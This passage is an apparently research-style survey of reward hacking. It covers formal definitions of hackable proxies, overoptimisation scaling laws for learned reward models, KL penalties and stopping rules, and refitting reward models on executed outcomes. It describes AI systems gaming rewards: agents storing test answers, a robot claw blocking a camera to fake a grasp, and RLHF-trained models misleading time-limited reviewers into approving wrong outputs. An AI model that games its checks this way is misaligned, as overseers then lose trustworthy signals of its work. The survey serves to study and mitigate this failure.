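# Reward hacking of hard-to-justify proxies, and whether checkable rewards prevent it

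## What reward hacking is and what it takes to check a judgment

Reward hacking is a failure of machine learning in which a system raises the score it is trained to maximise in ways that don't serve the goal behind the score, or that harm it. It occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called a reward. Training then adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it picks its next action, or its next words if it is a chatbot, to favour whatever earned higher rewards. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a household robot that gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses some if the mug breaks.

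That reward includes only what someone thought to write down. It is a *proxy reward*, the number that training maximises in place of the real goal. To find out whether a proxy has gone wrong, an experimenter needs a stronger measure of the goal to compare it with, called the *gold reward*, which can also be imperfect. In one language-model test in *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a small reward model (a model that learns from human preferences to output a score) as the proxy and a larger one as the gold reward. They did not train a policy on the larger one for comparison, because they had found that it too could be hacked under enough *optimisation pressure*, such as more training steps or choosing the best from more samples.

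*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that points would track progress in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats, and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably never have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon, so nobody could have found the fault by reading the reward function alone.

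Economics has an older name for the pattern, Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. One of several reasons a measure can fail in this way is that it shares a cause with the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) illustrates this with programming. Careful developers write correct code and also write tests for it, so tests are a sign of good code. A language model told to add tests can write them without taking the care that makes code correct.

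Rewarding the goal itself often doesn't work because agents achieve it too rarely. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back to the surface. Untrained agents succeed so seldom that a reward for success alone would teach them nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's running score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone of voice, are achieved often enough, but nobody can write down what counts as achieving them.

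### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Take an environment and a set of policies. Write T(π) for the true reward that a policy π collects on average, and P(π) for the proxy reward it collects. The proxy is *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

P(π′) > P(π) while T(π′) < T(π).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. A proxy can still be unhackable if it rates two policies as equal when their true values differ.

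The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so the true reward is [1,1,1], one point per clean room. The owner might mention only the attic, which gives the proxy reward [1,0,0], or only the attic and bedroom, which gives [1,1,0]. If the robot can either clean or skip each room, it has eight possible plans.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1,1,1] | Proxy [1,0,0] | Proxy [1,1,0] |
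|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The proxy [1,0,0] is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together (0 points), although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The proxy [1,1,0] is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's preference between two outcomes. Even so, a robot that maximises [1,1,0] gains no reward by entering the kitchen and may never clean it.

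Rounding off the values takes as much care as leaving rooms out. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy fails because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points) above the kitchen (1 point), even though the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. A proxy can leave out small things as long as their combined value doesn't exceed that of any single thing it includes.

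The proxy [1,1,0] is also safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one plan always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its expected proxy reward is 0.5 and its expected true reward is 1.5. A plan that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy even though it is the worse plan. The proxy was unhackable over the original eight plans, but it becomes hackable when random plans are allowed.

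Skalse and colleagues' first theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities. Over such a set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or equivalent to the goal, meaning it puts all policies in the same order as the goal does. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so both rewards are linear in those frequencies (the policy's "visit counts"). If two linear functions don't rise in exactly the same direction, there is some direction in which one goes up and the other goes down, and an open set has room for a small step that way. The theorem still applies if we keep only the policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, because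 each of these sets still contains an open set.

The second, more hopeful theorem is that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal. The proof starts from the true reward and gradually changes it into one that reverses some of its rankings. Two policies must tie before they swap places, and the reward function at the first tie is the proxy. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) found in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for instance, a reward function can only rank the first higher, rank the second higher, or tie them, so every proxy is equivalent to the goal, reverses it or is trivial. The paper calls the gap a minor oversight that doesn't affect the broader conclusions, which is reasonable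 because a set of policies with any variety in it will meet the condition.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions learned from data are almost certainly hackable. They concede that their definition is strict, "arguably too strict", and that a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking. The definition counts every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, including those over policies that no training run would find. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could in principle solve climate change and earn a poor score for it, though this has no practical importance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts proxy errors by their effect on training. In its account, a bad output can lead to reward hacking if its proxy reward exceeds that of the truly best output. If its proxy reward is middling, it may only slow training down, as the policy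 stalls near it. Some other errors are harmless or even useful.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition closer to practice. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that score ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. In their traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars move among human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes among human drivers. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely. The penalty for commuting time was about 25 times as large as under the base policy.

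This version has a threshold, unlike the definition of Skalse and colleagues, so it excludes results that are merely mediocre. Where to set the threshold is still a choice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws the line between benefit and harm at the value the world would have had if nobody had deployed the agent. The stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues is the right one for a guarantee in advance, but a comparison with a base policy is more informative for deciding after an experiment whether something went wrong.

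### Easy to maximise, hard to justify

Proxies that are easy to maximise but hard to justify are much more exposed to reward hacking than others. A policy can easily raise the score, but anyone who wants to show that an output deserved its score has to repeat the judgment.

Training can go in the wrong direction just because some points are easier to earn than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical case in which a model earns points for each listed item its answer satisfies. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn as much as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model may not reliably have, while the reminder is easy because any language model has read thousands of them. Maximising expected reward therefore gives the model no incentive to pursue the harder points first.

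The other half of the phrase, *re-performing* a judgment, means that the person who looks at the score afterwards confirms the judgment by doing the underlying work or evaluation again. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that tasks vary enormously in how much of this work a check requires. Checking a finished sudoku takes moments, much less time than solving it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that someone invents in a sentence may need years of study before anybody knows whether it works.

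Factorisations are easy to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks for the primes back. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The two factors are a *certificate*, material supplied with an answer that lets someone check it with less work than it took to produce. The checker only has to multiply the factors and compare the result with the target, so it makes no difference who offers them, why, or how persuasively.

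Reading a stranger's program closely can take as long as writing it, but a computer can check a new program in seconds using a good set of tests (inputs with known correct outputs). Wei describes this as research done in advance, because somebody worked out the right outputs once and every later check reuses them. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. A program that stores the expected answers to ten tests and returns them will pass all ten and be useless on any other input. Current coding agents game their tests, sometimes in cruder ways than this.

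A research proposal has no certificate or set of tests to check it against. A reviewer reads it and estimates whether the idea is new and whether it would work, and the only way to confirm the second estimate is to do the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), forty-three expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, some from human experts and some from a language model, and reviewers scored the results. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the figures for expected effectiveness. The AI ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83 as proposals but trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 after execution. They had clearly lost their lead, though the reversal was too small to be statistically significant idea by idea. The experiment measured misjudgment by experts, not reward hacking.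 But a policy trained to please reviewers of proposals could exploit this kind of error, and its designers would need months of laboratory work to notice.

Reinforcement learning makes checking harder because training has to score many outputs. Nobody can carry out thousands of research projects to grade thousands of proposals, so an easier judgment replaces the real one. According to Wei's "verifier's law", AI will become good at tasks in proportion to how easy they are to verify, and one of the conditions is that the check should correlate tightly with the quality of the solution. The traffic simulator shows why that condition matters, since speed correlated with good traffic only until training began to optimize for it.

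### Three questions about any check

A *verifier* is the program, person or model that decides whether an output earns reward. It can fail in three ways that need different fixes, so it helps to consider them separately.

**Does the verifier apply its criterion correctly?** A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim of the kind it checks. Multiplication, done properly, is sound for the claim that two numbers have a certain product. A test suite is sound for the claim that a program gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs, but not for the claim that the program is correct. Human judges can be unsound even when the criterion is simple and appropriate. Dharna and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people watched a robot claw on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The judges saw the scene from a single camera, and the robot learned to hold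 its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Automatic checks can also make mistakes. *Reward Engine* (2026), which has agents draft checks for office tasks such as reconciling spreadsheets, warns that a drafted check may read the wrong column or accept a near miss, and calls for testing every check on labelled counterexamples before anyone relies on it.

**Does the criterion capture the goal?** In the boat race, the verifier counted every point correctly, but points were the wrong thing to count. Even factorisation can have this problem: if the criterion is only that two whole numbers multiply to 91, then 1 and 91 pass as well as 7 and 13. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 fixes this, but for most human goals nobody knows the full list of conditions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that every source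 of reward in current use, whether human ratings, AI ratings or a program, reduces a complex goal to a simpler signal. For example, a program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a lucky guess with invented steps the same reward as a valid derivation.

**Does the check survive optimisation pressure?** A check can judge nearly everything people normally produce correctly and still fail on outputs that a search finds. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so no amount of data on human driving would have exposed the flaw in using average speed as a measure. The failure may also appear only after further optimisation. In a worked example with five possible outputs, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows true reward rising from about 0.31 to 0.68 as selection on the proxy gets harder, then falling towards 0.10. Someone who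 checked only at the peak would have concluded that the proxy was good.

A sound verifier with the right criterion should withstand any amount of search, because it has no false acceptances to find. But it still has to run on a machine and read its inputs from somewhere, and an agent may be able to interfere with the sensors or computer memory that produce its reward. Skalse and colleagues count this interference, which others call reward tampering, as a special case of reward hacking. For example, a policy that can write to the file where a multiplication check stores its result can mark a wrong product as correct.

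## Learned reward models and the cost of optimising them too hard

When nobody can write a program that checks a goal such as politeness or helpfulness, developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's judgments of it. They sample two answers to the same prompt, ask an annotator which is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, s. Training adjusts the model until differences between its numbers predict the annotators' choices. The usual assumption, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, is that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b with probability

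1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. For each comparison, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. A high score means the model predicts that people would pick this answer over most others.

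Developers then maximise the score in one of two ways. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the policy itself on the score. Either way the answers drift away from the ones annotators compared. The standard measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀,

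KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the policies are identical, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gave. For best-of-N, the usual formula is log N − (N−1)/N, which comes to 3.6 for N = 100.

### Where more optimisation starts to do harm

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the results get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of annotators. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both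 the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains erode. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

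Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised.

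The researchers acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

"Direct alignment" methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic one. Many of these policies learn to write longer answers, but correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

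Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy that diverges from its start by K can gain at most σ√(2K). The amount of preference data also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those. The expected maximum of that many draws grows only as the square root of log M. The smaller of the two limits applies, so the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K).

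They tested the data half of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in gold reward at each proxy's best setting. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the test could not distinguish between the two. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Returns to data therefore diminish steeply. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain.

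### What a correlated score is worth

A short derivation shows how much quality an imperfect score loses even when nothing goes badly wrong. Suppose a policy writes N answers, each with a proxy score P and a gold score G. Both scores follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) derive the expected gold score of the answer with the highest P.

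Because the scores are jointly Gaussian, each gold score splits into a part that follows the proxy and a part unrelated to it:

G = rP + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z is another standard bell-curve variable, independent of P. Best-of-N looks only at the values of P when it picks a winner, so the winner's Z is no better than anyone else's and averages zero. What remains is

expected gold score of the pick = r × (expected maximum of N draws).

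*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 2.508 for N = 100. With 100 candidates, a perfect scorer would therefore find an answer about 2.5 standard deviations above average, while a scorer with r = 0.5 would find one only 1.254 above. The expected maximum of six draws is 1.267, so a perfect scorer does slightly better with six candidates than the r = 0.5 scorer does with 100.

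To match the perfect scorer's result from 100 candidates, the weaker scorer (r = 0.5) needs an expected maximum of 2 × 2.508 = 5.015. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates the expected maximum as (0.2069 log log N + 0.942)⁴, which reaches that value at about 2.2 million candidates. Putting the large-N approximation √(2 log N) into the formula instead gives N^(1/r²), which is 100⁴, or 100 million. This is about 45 times too many because √(2 log N) is too high for small N. At N = 100 it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51, so the weaker scorer's target is set higher than the perfect scorer's actual result.

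Before a larger round of tests, Reddy and Karmakar registered a prediction that N^(1/r²) would be accurate at practical values of N. It was off by a factor of up to 24, while the exact form came within 3.4 percent. Their prediction that r would convert proxy gains into gold gains outside the Gaussian model also failed. In a set of programming puzzles, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of the gold reward that a perfect scorer would have found. Some AI judges of code, with a correlation of just 0.12, achieved 0.74. The ratio doesn't subtract the average reward, so part of the 0.74 is what a random pick would have earned. Still, a correlation measured over all answers can be a poor guide to the few at the top, which are the only ones best-of-N selects. A revised prediction based on how the scorer ranks answers had a median error of 4 percent for the AI judges.

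### From slower gains to losses

In the Gaussian model, the gold score never falls as long as r is above zero, because r times the expected maximum keeps growing with N. An imperfect proxy slows progress and overstates it, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues make the same point about a proxy equal to the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise. Their gold scores did fall, so this model cannot fully explain their results.

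Optimising harder can lower real quality when the proxy's errors are concentrated among its highest scores. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns it a higher proxy score than any answer without one, though its real quality is only average. Among the other answers, the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.5. Best-of-N picks a trick answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

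| N | Perfect scorer | r = 0.5 | r = 0.5, with one trick answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

Someone who checked 300 random answers by hand would have about a 74 percent chance of seeing no trick answers. Even best-of-100 looks fine, but by N = 10,000, best-of-N does no better than picking an answer at random.

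Gao and colleagues think most of the decline in their experiments came from errors of this general kind. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score length. Beyond some point, extra length no longer makes an answer better, but the annotators saw few answers that long, so the reward model still scores them highly and optimisation produces them.

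How soon the decline starts depends on the task and the scorer. Reddy and Karmakar used puzzles in which a short arithmetic program has to reproduce given outputs, and a crude learned scorer judged programs by which operations they contained. With about 50,000 possible programs, the gold reward of the scorer's picks peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, barely above the 0.079 of a random program. Selecting programs by running them reached 0.831. In a larger version with about 10 billion programs, the crude scorer's results levelled off instead of collapsing as Reddy and Karmakar had predicted, and a stronger scorer kept improving up to N = 4,096.

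Rare but enormous errors can also do damage. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If real quality is light-tailed, so that the extremes come from errors, these policies can be no better than the starting policy.

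The proof constructs a policy that produces huge errors more often, though still rarely. Suppose an error larger than t occurs with probability 1/t². Then errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million answers. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 answers raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.01. With errors above a million, the policy needs only one in 100,000 answers to get the same increase, and the divergence drops below 0.0002. This doesn't work with light tails. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), raising the average error by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6.

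Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores were mostly close to a bell curve, though one model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for inputs that would fool one of the models. If 1 percent of answers had used the best input found, reward would have risen by 0.026 and divergence by 13.35 units. So heavy tails probably aren't the main reason today's reward models fail. More likely, their errors depend on features of the answer, such as its length.

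### Holding the policy back

If a proxy is reliable only near the starting policy, the obvious remedy is to keep the policy there. Most preference training subtracts a penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises

proxy reward − β × KL,

with β now the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, and real quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the expected true reward without limit. Independence is a lot to ask. An error that favours long answers isn't independent of quality if length affects quality, and Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate the assumption. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

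In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier. At any given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but not higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Aouad and colleagues argue that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Their formula also depends on the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. That quantity is stylised, so the result is more useful for deciding how to change a budget than for setting one.

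#### Stopping before the turn

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the downturn with geometry. They describe a policy by its visit counts, meaning how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

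A simplified example shows why this matters. An assistant divides three units of effort between substance x, which takes two units of effort per unit, and polish y, which takes one, so 2x + y can't exceed 3. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y. Starting from zero, training raises x and y equally until the effort runs out at x = 1, y = 1. After that, training can raise the proxy only by trading each unit of substance for two of polish, so the proxy climbs from 2 to 3 while the true reward falls from 1 to 0. The angle between the two rewards was 45 degrees throughout, but the true reward began to fall only when the policy reached the effort limit.

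Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as training optimised the proxy. They also derived a stopping rule that requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule stops training when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, this threshold is 1. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 on the way to the limit and 0.45 along it, so the rule stops training at the corner, where the true reward is 1.

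The rule prevented a drop in true reward in every experiment, but using it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops training as soon as some reward function within the angle θ would start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The example also loses some reward, since spending all three units on substance would have given 1.5. If the true angle is larger than θ, the drop can be as bad as with no rule. Estimating the angle requires some information about the true reward, and estimating visit counts takes a lot of computation in large environments.

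#### Planning for the worst proxy error

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, in which a proxy is a score that correlates with the true reward under an ordinary base policy. Many different reward functions have the same correlation r with a given proxy. Their method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds impossible to compute, but the worst case has an exact formula. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's, by averaging the squared relative change in how often each action occurs. Then

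true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The term r·g is the same exchange rate as in the best-of-N result. The subtraction allows for possible harm from changes in behaviour that the proxy's gain doesn't account for.

Applying the formula to best-of-N, with bell-curve proxy scores and r = 0.5, shows what such a guarantee costs.

| N | Expected gain if both scores are Gaussian | Guaranteed gain |
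|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| 100 | 1.25 | −4.42 |

With six or more candidates, a correlation of 0.5 between the proxy and the reward doesn't guarantee that the picks are at least as good as random ones. With a hundred, they could be more than four standard deviations worse, because the reward can correlate with the proxy overall and still be terrible for the 1 percent of candidates that the proxy ranks highest. A developer who insisted on a guarantee against this would have to give up most of the likely gain.

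The guarantee also requires that the true reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and that the policy never does anything the base policy never did, because nothing limits how bad such an action could be. Liu and colleagues have no principled way to choose r. In their five test environments, which include traffic control and preference training for a language model, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The resulting policies beat Laidlaw and colleagues' method in the worst case and stayed competitive on the actual true reward, so in practice the caution reduced performance less than the formula might suggest.

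Optimisation can be less cautious when more is known about the goal. In a variant of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time, which rules out many strange reward functions. This variant's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features that were not among those known.

### Refitting the reward model on real outcomes

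Restricting the policy leaves the proxy's errors in place. Developers can also correct those errors by collecting new labels on the policy's current outputs and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues' curves give a rough estimate of the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay constant across stages and that the distances add up. Retraining does not reduce the losses already included in α, which come from ordinary noise in the scores.

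Reddy and Karmakar want the new labels to come from events instead of opinions. In their proposal, proof-carrying cognition, a system states its reasoning as claims with probabilities attached. A learned model scores the claims immediately so training can continue. Some claims are settled later, when a program runs or a forecast comes due, and the learned model trains only on those results.

Their most realistic test used a small part of this scheme. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps to solve short Python problems, and compared four versions of the training. Three versions used a deliberately simple reward model, which looked at surface features and the structure of the code without running it, and which they first fitted to 1,600 programs with known test results. One of these left the reward model frozen, another refitted it every 25 steps using the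 real test results of 10 percent of recent programs, and the third refitted it just as often using an AI judge's estimates of those results. The fourth version rewarded the test results directly.

| Source of reward | Final proxy reward | Final executed reward | Peak executed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on an AI judge's estimates | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
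| Refitted on real test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real test results | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

Executed reward is the reward calculated by running the tests on the programs. With the frozen reward model, executed reward fell 90 percent from its peak, even as the proxy reward reached the highest level of any version. The policy ended up writing useless fragments about 17 tokens long. When the researchers refitted the reward model on real results, the policy wrote programs of ordinary length and ended with six times as much executed reward. It also stayed much closer to its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.096 compared with 1.35, although all four versions had the same small KL penalty.

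The 90 percent fall somewhat exaggerates the damage from reward hacking, because executed reward also fell by a third from its peak when the tests themselves were the reward and there was no proxy to hack. It is better to compare final values, which were 86 percent lower with the frozen model than with direct testing, and 14 percent lower with the refitted one. Each version was run only once, and the reward model was very weak, so the exact ratios could easily change.

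The version with the AI judge shows how much fresh labels help even when they are inaccurate. The judge's estimates were off by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting on them recovered much of the loss, but the policy still drifted towards short, poor programs.

Several of Reddy and Karmakar's other predictions about refitting failed. They had expected the reward model's errors on freshly tested programs to rise whenever the gap between proxy and executed reward grew. The rank correlation between the two was 0.06, far below their pass mark of 0.5. Refitting repaired the reward model, but the errors it corrected were not a useful warning of how badly the policy was exploiting it, so developers would need a separate way to tell when 10 percent is too little.

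In the arithmetic puzzles, labelling the programs that the scorer currently preferred was about ten times as efficient as labelling random ones. The same was predicted for real code, but the prediction was wrong. Tests ruled out two explanations, that the scorer was too weak to choose useful examples and that its choices covered too little ground. In another experiment, refitting an AI judge of code on real outcomes didn't improve its picks. The judge's first choice was already perfect on 34 of 40 problems, so there was little room for improvement.

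The simplest way to refit a judge is to keep its ranking and rescale its scores to match real outcomes on average. This can't change which answer wins best-of-N, because best-of-N depends only on the ranking. Rescaling cut the average error by 30 percent but made the worst cases worse. These judges mostly scored too low, so the correction raised scores across the board, including those of bad programs the judges had already overrated. For those programs, the average gap between score and real outcome grew from 0.52 to 0.76. A refitted model has to learn which features make an answer misleading, which takes both the right features and enough examples.

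Refitting also needs outcomes that are quick and cheap to obtain, which short Python programs provide and research proposals don't.

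## Judging work without redoing it

Most judgments of quality can't be settled by running a test or comparing a forecast with what happened, and repeating a review more carefully takes more work than the original review. People therefore look for easier checks. They might consider how well the reviewer has judged similar work before, ask someone else, or read the logs of how the work was done.

### Reviewers under a time limit

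A reviewer's past accuracy can stop being a good guide once a model is trained to win that reviewer's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers so they could grade both the reviewers and the model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy on a learned model of human preferences.

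In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. People with no time limit had already determined the right answer. A reviewer saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average. A reviewer had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run tests. Most of the 35 reviewers in the first task described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The ten reviewers in the second task were students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

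Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on this kind of argument, and the other used a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how reviewers worked and found that reviewers wrote two or three simple tests per program. They therefore set the proxy reward to 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, and 0 otherwise. This crude rule predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer's verdict did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively.

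| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Reviewers' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

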